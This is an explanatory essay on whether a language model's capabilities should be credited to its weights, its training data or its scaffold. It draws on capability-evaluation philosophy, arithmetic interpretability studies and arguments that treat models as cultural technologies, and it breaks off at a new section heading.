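# Whether a Language Model's Abilities Should Be Credited to the Model, Its Training Data or Its Scaffold

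## What it means to say that a language model can do something

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of mostly human writing to predict how a text continues. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and research tools around such models. When one of these products passes a bar exam, finds a flaw in software or plans a chemical synthesis, people commonly say that "the model" can do it. This leaves open whether the credit belongs to the trained program, the people who wrote the text it learned from, or the program together with the software around it.

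A chemist may want to know which catalysts researchers have reported for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide with electricity, and what share of the current each one puts into the wanted product (its Faradaic efficiency). No single paper contains the answer. *AskChem* (Yan, Martiniani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a question of this kind, with and without a search service that Yan and colleagues had built. The service indexes 2.4 million separate findings from 147,000 papers, each stored with a quotation and the identifier of its source. Without it, the model gave 14 citations, 6 of which had identifiers that led to no paper. With it, the model gave 22 citations, all of which led to real papers. Over 30 such questions, using the service raised the share of working identifiers from 88.3% to 100% and nearly doubled the number of verified citations per answer.

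These figures measure whether the cited papers exist, not whether the answers are right. Another measure, the score for quantitative detail tied to a citation, worsened from 8.1 to 5.9. If the answer with search was still a good one, "GPT-5.5 can answer this question" sounds true, but it could mean different things. It could be a claim about what has the ability (GPT-5.5, or GPT-5.5 plus the index), where the ability came from, or what would take it away.

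In ordinary life, it is easy to distinguish who has an ability, where it came from and what is needed to use it. A woman who needs glasses to read Russian has the ability herself, even though she learned it from a teacher and cannot use it without her glasses. With language models, it is much less obvious which part corresponds to the reader, which to the teacher and which to the glasses, so it helps to know how the parts fit together.

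### From predicted text to a cited answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build language models in stages. They first collect a corpus, the body of text the model will learn from. During pre-training, the network predicts text from the corpus, and an algorithm responds to its errors by adjusting the weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside the network. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a chemistry question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, as an exam paper would.

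The weights hold what the model learned in training, but the model cannot look up documents in them. This is presumably why GPT-5.5 on its own could produce identifiers that looked correct but did not resolve to any paper. The general form of an identifier is easy to predict, but the exact digits of one paper's identifier are hard to recall.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the core of a language model as a function $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Other software then turns the scores into probabilities, typically by the rule

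$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again. The number $T$, the temperature, is a setting outside the network. At a low $T$ the highest-scoring token nearly always wins; at a high $T$ the choice is closer to random. So even a plain chat with no tools depends on something besides the weights.

In post-training, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. Later training can change scores a great deal. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a set of research problems about materials, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 36.7% to 55.4% after further training for the field. That put it level with GPT-6-Astra, the best general-purpose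 model in the comparison, at 53.7% (the gap is within the margin of error). We cannot tell from these two scores whether the extra training gave the model a new ability or brought out one it already had. Elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model can give, includes further training as well as better prompts and tools, so the line between adding an ability and eliciting one is blurred.

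The scaffold is the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model acts. A typical scaffold for searching describes the search tool in the model's input, along with the format for requesting a search. When the model's output contains a request in that format, the scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the input and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model outputs a finished answer. Throughout this process, the network only scores tokens. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes the usual design for scientific questions, in which the tools around the central model include a search by meaning rather than by keyword, a tool that follows citations from paper to paper, and a question-answering tool that is itself a language model.

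A model with its scaffold makes a system. GPT-5 is a model in this sense, and ChatGPT is a system.

### Who has it, where it came from, what would remove it

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define the model as the function $p_\theta$, fixed by its architecture and weights, and treat everything else as background conditions. They regard this choice as largely conventional, and they allow that a sufficiently complex scaffold amounts to a new model. They also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do using it. For example, a model that cannot create malware might still enable an inexperienced programmer to create some. In the catalyst case, then, the ability might belong to GPT-5.5, to GPT-5.5 with the index, or to a chemist who uses both.

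Determining where an ability comes from requires a different kind of evidence. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2025) presents 971 automatically generated chemistry questions, many of which require combining facts from separate papers. In one example, one text reports that carbon dioxide can yield formic acid, and another reports that formic acid can replace toxic carbon monoxide in a family of reactions. The question describes the acid without naming it and asks for the reactions. Claude Sonnet 3.7, in extended reasoning mode, answered 46% of the full set correctly from its weights alone and 84% when it also received the source texts. On an older set of chemistry questions drawn from Wikipedia, it scored 65% without the texts and 87% with them.

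When the models were given the texts, the two sets of questions were about equally hard. Without the texts, the Wikipedia questions were much easier. Khodadad and colleagues suggest this is because every model they tested had trained on Wikipedia, whereas the new questions came from more recent papers. The Wikipedia questions also tend to chain fewer facts, which may explain part of the gap. The models date from early 2025 and their scores are out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it tests whether training data affects what a model gets right.

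The origin of the catalyst answer is even more complicated. GPT-5.5 learned to read chemistry from its training data, but the efficiencies it reported with search came from abstracts that the index returned. Chemists had measured those values, and other language models had split the papers into individual findings.

We can learn what an ability depends on by removing things and checking whether the ability remains. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 three times to find a cheap, non-toxic semiconductor that a laboratory could make and that nobody had yet tried in a solar cell. They changed only the tools between requests.

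| Tools available | Compound proposed | Plan for making it |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal database, predictive models, literature, and a graph of 17.4 billion computed reactions | Sr₂ZnP₂ | Ingredients, crucible and firing temperatures, checked against computed reaction energies |
| The same without the reaction graph | KCuZrS₃ | A general method, with temperatures left to a 1992 paper that the agent could not open |
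| Web search only | Ba₃Zr₂S₇, already grown as crystals in 2019 | A recipe adapted from films of a related compound |

Each row is a single run, so some of the difference may be chance. Removing the reaction graph also removed the research group's written procedures and its table of facts about compounds, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered. Pires and colleagues checked the first compound by calculation but did not make it. Even so, the quality of the synthesis plan depended on the tools.

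This does not show that the tools had the ability. Ranking the reaction graph's routes only by the energy they release matched the ingredients chemists choose less often than chance would, because the most energetic reactions use substances that nobody handles in air. The graph's suggestions had to be judged, and in these runs the model judged them. The experiment did not test a weaker model with the same tools.

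### An ability and its display

"Can" is also ambiguous in ordinary speech, where it may refer to a general ability or to what someone can do on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin contrast the claim that Jian can hit a home run with the claim that Jian can hit one on the next pitch. Most claims about models are general, so one success is weak evidence for them. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any text, including a flawless survey of catalysts, but nobody would say that it knows chemistry. A general ability requires success with some reliability over a range of questions.

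A single failure is also weak evidence about what a model can do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a capable model can still fail because of an unlucky draw of tokens, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the software that extracts its answer. It therefore defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. This is the practical reason for using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers.

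A benchmark score records how a model performed under particular conditions, and a model can have an ability that it doesn't display under those conditions. Philosophers make a similar point about dispositions such as fragility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as related to abilities though nominally distinct from them. A glass in a padded box is fragile even if it never breaks. Likewise, in an example from Harding and Sharadin, a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that skill in a badly lit room where he gets them wrong. Conversely, if he has memorised the label of every vase in the test, a perfect score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

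A capability is what a system can do reliably under some suitable conditions, whether or not it does it on a given occasion. The definition depends heavily on which conditions count as suitable. Rewording a confusing prompt seems only to remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already has, whereas putting the answer in the prompt would make almost any program "able" to give it. Supplying the source texts, as Khodadad and colleagues did, falls between these cases, and whether it is fair depends on which ability is being tested. The texts are fair conditions for testing whether a model can connect facts on the page, and the relevant score is then 84%. If the model must also know the chemistry, the relevant score is 46%, because the texts supply part of what is being tested. Harding and Sharadin propose a stricter criterion, on which a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed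 when it "tried". The main difficulty is saying what trying could be for a network that scores tokens.

### The candidates for credit, and what hangs on the choice

The trained model may have the ability itself, while prompts and tools only provide the conditions it needs to use it. The credit may instead belong to the people who wrote the training data, if the model mostly passes on and recombines what they worked out. Or the ability may belong to the model and scaffold together, and neither has it alone.

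These ways of assigning credit can be compatible. Someone can credit the people who wrote the corpus with the origin of a skill and still hold that the model now has it, just as a student's Russian can come from a teacher and still be the student's own ability. The views conflict when people draw conclusions from them about what a model will do in new conditions, and two such conclusions matter in practice.

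Whether an ability is credited to the model, its training data or its scaffold affects which systems count as dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents typically commit a developer to specified protections once its AI reaches a set level of capability. Several developers also added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. If a dangerous ability belongs to the model and scaffold together, a test that finds no danger covers only the scaffold the testers used. That matters most for models whose weights are public, since the developer cannot recall them and anyone may build a better scaffold later. If the ability comes mainly from particular texts, removing those texts before training is an obvious precaution.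 If the worry is what people can do with a model, testers need to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the other resources they have.

The other concerns how far skill will grow. The same assessment treats a wide range of outcomes for 2030 as plausible, from a plateau near the level of late 2025 to dramatic acceleration. One possible limit is an imitation ceiling, a point beyond which a learner trained to copy people cannot improve. Those who think a model's skill is copied from humans have much more reason to expect such a ceiling than those who think post-training and scaffolds add abilities of their own. Both groups could cite a case that Pires and colleagues mention. In 2026, systems of several AI agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which Andrew Wiles had published a proof for human readers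 in 1995.

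## The case for crediting the model

People who credit an ability to the trained model usually think that the weights hold the skill, and that prompts and tools let the model use it. Harding and Sharadin turn this idea into a definition that evaluators can apply, by spelling out what it would mean for a model to succeed reliably when it "tried". Later work on testing AI has taken up their definition, including *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) and *Just aware enough* (2026), which deals with tests for awareness.

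### Why the right answer is not enough

To test an ability, an evaluator has to decide what the queries are and what counts as success. For adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it outputs their sum. The evaluator then has to turn each query into an input. The pair 23 and 34 can become "What is 23 + 34?" or "Add 34 to 23", and Harding and Sharadin count the choice of wording as a background condition.

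They think most people in machine learning already use a rough definition, by which a model can do a task if it reliably does it under some background conditions. They set three requirements for a good definition (reliability, a distinction between competence and performance, and non-coincidence) and argue that the rough one fails the last.

Requiring reliability rules out lucky successes, such as those of UNIFORM, a program that picks tokens at random. How reliable a model has to be depends on the task. For writing hate speech, even one success may be a concern.

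For ordinary skills, reliability comes in degrees. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models 100 addition problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked for just the answer. These models are no longer the newest, but the pattern is instructive. Without a tool for running code, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Many errors were in "close carries", where the digits in a column add up to 9 and the model wrongly carries a one, or add up to 10 and it fails to. These slips seemed to be largely independent of each other. If a model slips with probability $p$ at each close carry, and we ignore other errors, it gets a problem with $n$ close carries right with probability

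$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, for example, it would solve about 82% of problems that have 20 close carries. Such a model doesn't stop being able to add at any particular length, so whether it "can add" depends on how long the numbers are and how many mistakes we accept.

Harding and Sharadin take from Noam Chomsky's linguistics the distinction between competence, which is having an ability, and performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. Bad lighting hampers their vase expert, Kevin, and many things can hamper a language model in a similar way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model tested on whether it can follow a person's false belief. The model may be unable to reply in the required format but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

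Non-coincidence requires the model to succeed by doing the task, rather than by doing something else that happens to give the same result. A model that memorises the labels doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does Kevin, who sorts vases by their condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin give two examples from addition. An answer of 57 is no evidence that the model can add if the user wrote "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", or if the model was told to output a random number between 50 and 60.

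The rough definition cannot exclude such cases. Suppose an evaluator works out every sum in advance and puts the answer in the prompt, with an instruction to output it. Any model that follows the instruction will give the right sum every time, so there are background conditions under which it reliably "adds".

There are real cases like Kevin's worn vases. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study of BERT, an early language model, by McCoy and colleagues. BERT scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises, but largely by using three shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did much worse on examples the researchers wrote to make the shortcuts give wrong answers.

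### What "trying" means for a network

To exclude coincidence, Harding and Sharadin borrow an idea that goes back at least to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1910. On the simplest version, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. They adapt this to a model $M$ and a task $X$ as follows:

$$M \text{ can do } X \iff \text{under some conditions } B, \text{ reliably across queries } q:\ \text{if } T_B(q) \text{ then } S_B(q).$$

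$S_B(q)$ means that the model's output succeeds at $X$. $T_B(q)$, which replaces trying, means that the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at $X$.

In this sense, a model is trying to add if the assumption that it is adding predicts its outputs better than alternative assumptions, such as that it is copying, multiplying or guessing. Trying in this sense does not require a will or an intention. Harding and Sharadin propose to check this by perturbation, which means changing the input and observing the output. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes.

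An evaluator running the test on "What is 23 + 34?" first records the answer, 57. She then changes 23 to 24 and checks that the answer changes. Finally, she restores the 23, asks for "the sum of 23 and 34", and checks that the answer is 57 again. The same changes give different results on the two trick prompts.

| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Reword the sum | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
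| What is 23 + 34? | Answer changes | Answer stays 57 | Yes |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | No |
| The same question after an instruction to give a random number from 50 to 60 | Answer probably changes | Answer probably changes | No |

The evaluator can also test the rival explanation that the model is repeating the number in the instruction. If it is, changing that number to 62 should change the output to 62, and replacing "output" with "say" should make no difference.

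An answer can pass this test and still be wrong. A model that gives 67 for 23 + 34 and 68 for 24 + 34, and keeps to both answers when the wording changes, is attempting to add but failing. In the full evaluation, the evaluator runs many queries under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks how many of the rest are correct. If the model reliably succeeds on its attempts under any one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and to be wary of claiming an ability when the model attempted only a narrow range of queries.

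### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture because this fits how people already talk about models and test them. People use the name GPT-4 for the same model whichever chips it runs on, and evaluators routinely change the prompt, the temperature or the tools while keeping the weights the same. Harding and Sharadin put even the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, outside the model, although developers train a network with one particular tokeniser. In support, they point out that researchers have improved language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles by splitting the text differently.

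Whether the tokeniser counts as part of the model affects how we judge GPT-5's ability to add. The tokeniser divides a string of digits into groups of three, with any one or two left over forming a shorter group at the end. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-5 is therefore worse at adding numbers of other lengths if the tokeniser is part of the model, but if the tokeniser is a background condition, those lengths are only poor conditions for exercising its ability.

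Harding and Sharadin suggest that it makes sense to count a feature as part of a model to the extent that it stays the same across all evaluations of that model. They call this the "fixed point" perspective. GPT-5's users cannot replace its tokeniser, which is a reason to count the tokeniser as part of the model. However, users can indirectly change how the tokeniser groups digits by putting separators between them, and Bie and colleagues cite earlier research in which this made GPT-4 more accurate.

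The rule makes the boundary depend partly on what evaluators do. If every test of a product used the same search tool, the tool would count as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin can accept this because they think the best boundary is the one most useful for evaluation. But this dependence on evaluators weakens any claim that an ability belongs to the weights as a matter of fact.

The boundary does clarify what prompts and post-training do. Harding and Sharadin suggest that showing a model a few solved examples helps partly by getting it to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. They argue that training on human preferences mostly makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks and leaves its ability to do them intact. One reason to think so is that a little further training undoes the effect. Similarly, if a filter blocked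 every harmful output, the model would still have the ability, although the product as a whole would not.

Further training changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a new model. Harding and Sharadin still treat the result as evidence about the original model if the further training used very little computing power compared with the original training. On this view, the amount of materials science training Qwen3.5 needed helps determine whether that training added new abilities or brought out ones the model already had.

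### How much help is too much

The definition requires success only under *some* background conditions. This is reasonable, even if it may seem to credit models with abilities too easily, because different prompts suit different models. Giving two models the same prompt can handicap one of them, and Harding and Sharadin recommend comparing each model under its own best conditions. Someone who tries many prompts may find one that does well by luck, but testing it on new problems would reveal that.

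The definition also excludes cases where the prompt contains the answer. The model is then copying, so its outputs fail the perturbation test and the evaluator discards them.

Tools are a harder case. When Bie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for running code, it usually wrote a short program to calculate the sum and was far more accurate than without the tool. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result. When the tool works, the answer changes with the numbers and should stay the same under rewording, so the model counts as trying to find the sum, and it succeeds. If the tool is a background condition, then Gemini 2.5 Pro's weights can add 100-digit numbers, even though an ordinary program did the adding.

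Harding and Sharadin could reply that an evaluator can define the task more narrowly, so that the network itself has to calculate the sum. They explicitly allow tests of success that concern a model's internal states. The evaluator can also specify which conditions stay fixed. For a chatbot on a website, only the user's prompt varies, so the relevant ability is whatever the right prompt can get the chatbot to do with the site's own tools. These replies avoid the odd conclusion, but they depend on the evaluator's choice of task and conditions. The objection succeeds to the extent that the definition alone does not determine whether to credit long addition to Gemini or to Gemini with a code tool.

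The definition can be too generous in another way. In logic, an ordinary "if… then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. UNIFORM never tries to add, so on that reading it would be trivially true that it succeeds whenever it tries. Harding and Sharadin's warning about narrow ranges of attempts keeps evaluators from drawing this conclusion, but the definition itself also needs to exclude it.

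Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case, in which post-training works so well that no prompt can get a model even to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people, such as someone who could never bring herself to try. Harding and Sharadin suggest a possible amendment, based on work by Mandelkern and colleagues, under which a model has an ability only if some action is practically available to it and would typically lead to success if the model tried it. For a model that outputs only text, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action. The model in the hate speech case would then not have the ability.

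However, the amendment blurs the line between a model that cannot do something and one that hardly ever will, because availability comes in degrees and depends on the prompt. That line matters a great deal for harmful abilities, since a determined user may try thousands of prompts.

### Who decides what the best explanation is

Two evaluators may disagree about which changes to an input are relevant. In an addition problem, it is easy to separate the numbers from the wording, but in translation almost any change to the wording changes the task. Harding and Sharadin concede this, and also that it can be unclear how much an evaluator must reword a question before the model can no longer be relying on a memorised answer.

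The main reply from those who credit the model is that the choice between explanations is not simply a matter of taste, because explanations can be judged by their predictions. If "BERT is following the logic" and "BERT is matching words" make different predictions about a new example, an evaluator can write that example and test the model on it. Fixing the test in advance also stops her from adjusting it to get the result she wants. She doesn't have to settle whether models have minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the similarly modest position that some talk of a language model's mental states is justified, particularly when it assumes little about what those states are.

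The perturbation test can make a model look more reliable than it is when its errors are random. Suppose a model makes a carrying error in a 40-digit sum under one wording and gets the sum right under another. The answer has changed although the sum has not, so on a strict reading neither output counts as an attempt, and the evaluator discards both. The remaining problems are mostly ones the model gets right every time.

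A better approach is to identify attempts from the pattern of errors over many problems. Close carries and misaligned digits explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes in Bie and colleagues' tests, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. People make the same mistakes when they do long addition badly. A model that was guessing or copying would rarely make them, so an evaluator should count them as failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin can accept this, since they present their test as only one way to check whether a model is trying.

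Rewording problems can also have a consistent effect on accuracy. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 2,520 multiplication problems in three formats. The model solved 96.9% of them as computer code, 75.4% as bare symbols and 65.3% as word problems. The scores alone don't show whether the model has one skill that some formats bring out better than others or learned to multiply separately for each format.

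### Looking inside the network

No behavioural test can distinguish between mechanisms that always produce the same answers. An extreme example is the philosopher Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up every reply in a table. Harding and Sharadin accept that their test cannot distinguish two abilities that lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. They expect that finding out what a model is trying to do may require looking at the computation inside it.

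Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers traced patterns of activity in the network, called features, and matched them to meanings such as "a number ending in 6". One set of features estimated the sum at around 92. Another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the answer had to end in 5. Together these gave 95. The researchers found that the model neither relied on a memorised table of sums nor used the method children learn in school.

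The researchers then tested this account by suppressing features in the network. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column and left the rest of the sum unchanged. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91 instead of the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the account is incomplete.

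The researchers also found the feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one example, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes are numbered from a base year of 1959, so adding 36 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

An evaluator who looked only at answers to sums would not have thought to include a journal reference. She could show that a model's answers change with the numbers, but she would have to rule out other explanations one at a time. The experiment shows that a single component does the same job in both settings, which is strong evidence that the model is not just recalling the text "36 + 59 = 95". The model does seem to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

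Other researchers have found similar methods in other models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) describes a model that approximates a sum and then corrects it by working out the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a large set of simple rules that each respond to a particular pattern in the numbers. No single rule is likely to work for every sum, but together they usually produce the answer.

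Naganna and colleagues used this approach to investigate the gap between formats. In three Llama-3 models, they looked for the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic in code, in symbols and in word problems. They measured a neuron's importance by replacing its activity with its activity on a different problem and checking how much the output changed. A small group of neurons was important in all three formats. Disabling it severely damaged arithmetic in every format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

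Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model had solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come mostly from different states of the same mechanism rather than from separate mechanisms for each format.

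The repair is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may have copied the finished answer from the successful run, along with or instead of a better way of working it out. In Llama-3-8B, the copied neurons were in layers 16 and above, and the answer could be read from the network's internal state from about layer 19. The stronger evidence is that disabling the same neurons damages performance in all three formats. This supports the view that Llama has one multiplication skill that works better in some formats than others, at least for whole-number problems with answers below 1,000.

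Critics may reply that a set of shortcuts is not an ability to add. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that heuristics do not explain success that is robust across varied circumstances. Harding and Sharadin say that if Kevin had a shortcut that worked on every vase, he could fairly be said to detect forgeries. These positions are similar in that both depend on where the shortcuts fail. BERT's shortcuts failed on ordinary sentences. Claude's combination of a rough estimate and an exact last digit gives the right answer as long as the estimate is close enough. A person who added this way and was rarely wrong would count as able to add, and it is hard to see why a model should have to use the school method when people do not.

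Evidence from inside a network has gaps. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports three kinds of intervention on how models handle carrying, none of which supported a simple causal account. In one, the researchers took two versions of a model from different stages of post-training and gave each version both versions' written solutions to 100 addition problems. The supplied reasoning clearly affected the answers, but in much the same way for both versions. The other two interventions changed the networks' internal activity directly. The paper cautions that these results do not show that information about carrying is absent from the network. Failing to find a mechanism is therefore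 only weak evidence against an ability, even though finding one is good evidence for it.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which did not match what they had observed. Anthropic suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly and developed its own strategies for it. If so, the explanation came from human authors in a way that the method did not, even though people wrote most of the text that the model trained on.

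## The case for crediting the people whose text it learned from

When Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, it was imitating explanations that people had written, although it had reached the answer, 95, in another way. Those who credit the people who wrote the training text think that most of what language models do is closer to imitating an explanation than to how the model did the addition. When a model writes a good letter or fixes a program, they say, it is mainly giving its user access to what other people worked out and wrote down.

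### Dealing with other people through a machine

The best-known version of this view appears in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), written by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. The paper compares language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies rather than with people. Its main example is someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. She seems to be dealing with a machine, but on the paper's account she is dealing through it with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's outputs during post-training.

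Farrell and colleagues use a comparison with markets to explain why they think a model does more than a library catalogue. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises a great deal of scattered knowledge. A baker can respond to a rise in the price of wheat without knowing which harvest failed. The price is useful partly because it leaves out nearly all the detail. Farrell and colleagues think that a model condenses a vast body of text in a similar way, and that people can then do new things with the result, such as turning an ornate argument into a plain one. They expect a model to be most accurate in situations that are common in its training data and least accurate in rare or new ones.

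Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, thinks that a model asked for a regular expression (a compact pattern for searching text) is connecting the user with the people who used to answer questions on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to an individual and dies with its owner, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored in forms others can learn. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn to use it. Shalizi thinks language models supply intellect. They have learned nearly all the formulas and templates that people write with, and access to these may make their users more capable.

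Farrell and Shalizi develop the idea in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They write that a model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training text, and that users are under the illusion that they are dealing with just a machine and not "an assemblage of people". Researchers with the right access can trace some of these connections from an output back to particular texts.

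These writers do not rule out machines having abilities of their own. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not explore the world and revise its ideas in response, as people do. But they judged in early 2025 that all existing systems were very far from doing this, and that making language models larger would not enable them to do it.

### The dataset as the cause

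James Betker had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI when he wrote *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). He noticed that nearly all networks trained on the same dataset gave similar results, as long as they had enough weights and trained for long enough. Image generators with quite different designs produced the same images. Betker concluded that the dataset alone determines how a model behaves, and that names like "ChatGPT" and "Claude" therefore refer to datasets rather than to weights.

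Harding and Sharadin choose nearly the opposite, identifying a model with its architecture and weights. They would say that two networks Betker trained on the same images are separate models, even if nobody could tell their outputs apart.

### Borrowed skill and bought skill

Philosophers were discussing machines that display other people's abilities long before large language models existed. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation of that length in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. Each time the user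 replies, the machine repeats the search using the whole conversation so far.

The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that very conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his intelligence.

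Block's programmers write out the answers in advance. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that enough training data can have much the same effect. A program could store a vast number of situations from a video game in a table, each with a good move. In a new situation, it would find the most similar stored one and make the same move. With enough entries it could play extremely well, and Chollet says that its developers would have "bought" this skill. More entries would improve its play but would not help it with anything very different from what it has stored.

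One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, a program that trained on 45,000 years' worth of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found strategies that reliably beat it. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. If a person reaches that level, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing how to play. Chollet thinks we cannot infer this about a program. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

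OpenAI Five trained by playing against itself, so skill gained through training need not come from other people. Chollet's argument is a reason to doubt that a skilful system is intelligent, but crediting the people who wrote its training text requires the further claim that the skill was theirs.

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that none of the writers states in full:

1. Patterns in the training data determine what a model does.
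2. Those patterns record the skills of the people who produced the data.
3. The credit for a success belongs to whoever has the skill that explains it.

If all three claims are true, the credit for what a language model does belongs to the people who produced its training data.

### Does the data determine what a model does?

Betker's post reports an impression from many training runs and gives no measurements. The impression may well be right, but only for networks with enough weights and training. A small network trained briefly on the same data will behave differently, so the data is not the only thing that matters.

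Even when large networks converge, this shows less than Betker claims. Suppose ten good students read the same textbook and give the same exam answers. The textbook explains why their answers agree, but the students also had to be able to learn from it. Similarly, the dataset may explain why two networks behave alike without fully explaining why either can do the task.

What the learner contributes is clearest when a prompt is new. Shalizi describes a language model as an estimate of how text is distributed. Given a prompt $x$, the model's output $y$ is a sample from the estimated probability

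$$p(y \mid x).$$

If nobody has written that exact prompt, the corpus contains no continuation of it to copy. The model can still respond sensibly because it treats the prompt as similar to others in the corpus, a technique statisticians call smoothing. But the corpus does not list which prompts are similar. Similarly, Chollet argues that his table's ability to handle new situations depends entirely on the rule for measuring similarity, however many entries the table has.

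Betker could reply that if all large networks end up treating the same prompts as similar, the data must determine that too. This may be largely correct, but finding those similarities would still require a learner, even if many different learners could find them. The most direct way to find out how much depends on the data is to change the data, for example by training a model only on old text.

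Some training data also has no human author. In reinforcement learning with automatic checks, the model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each attempt. Counting these attempts as part of the dataset strengthens the claim that the dataset determines behaviour, but weakens the claim that it records human skill. People usually wrote the problems and the checking program, so they would still deserve some of the credit.

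### Can a model do only what people have already written about?

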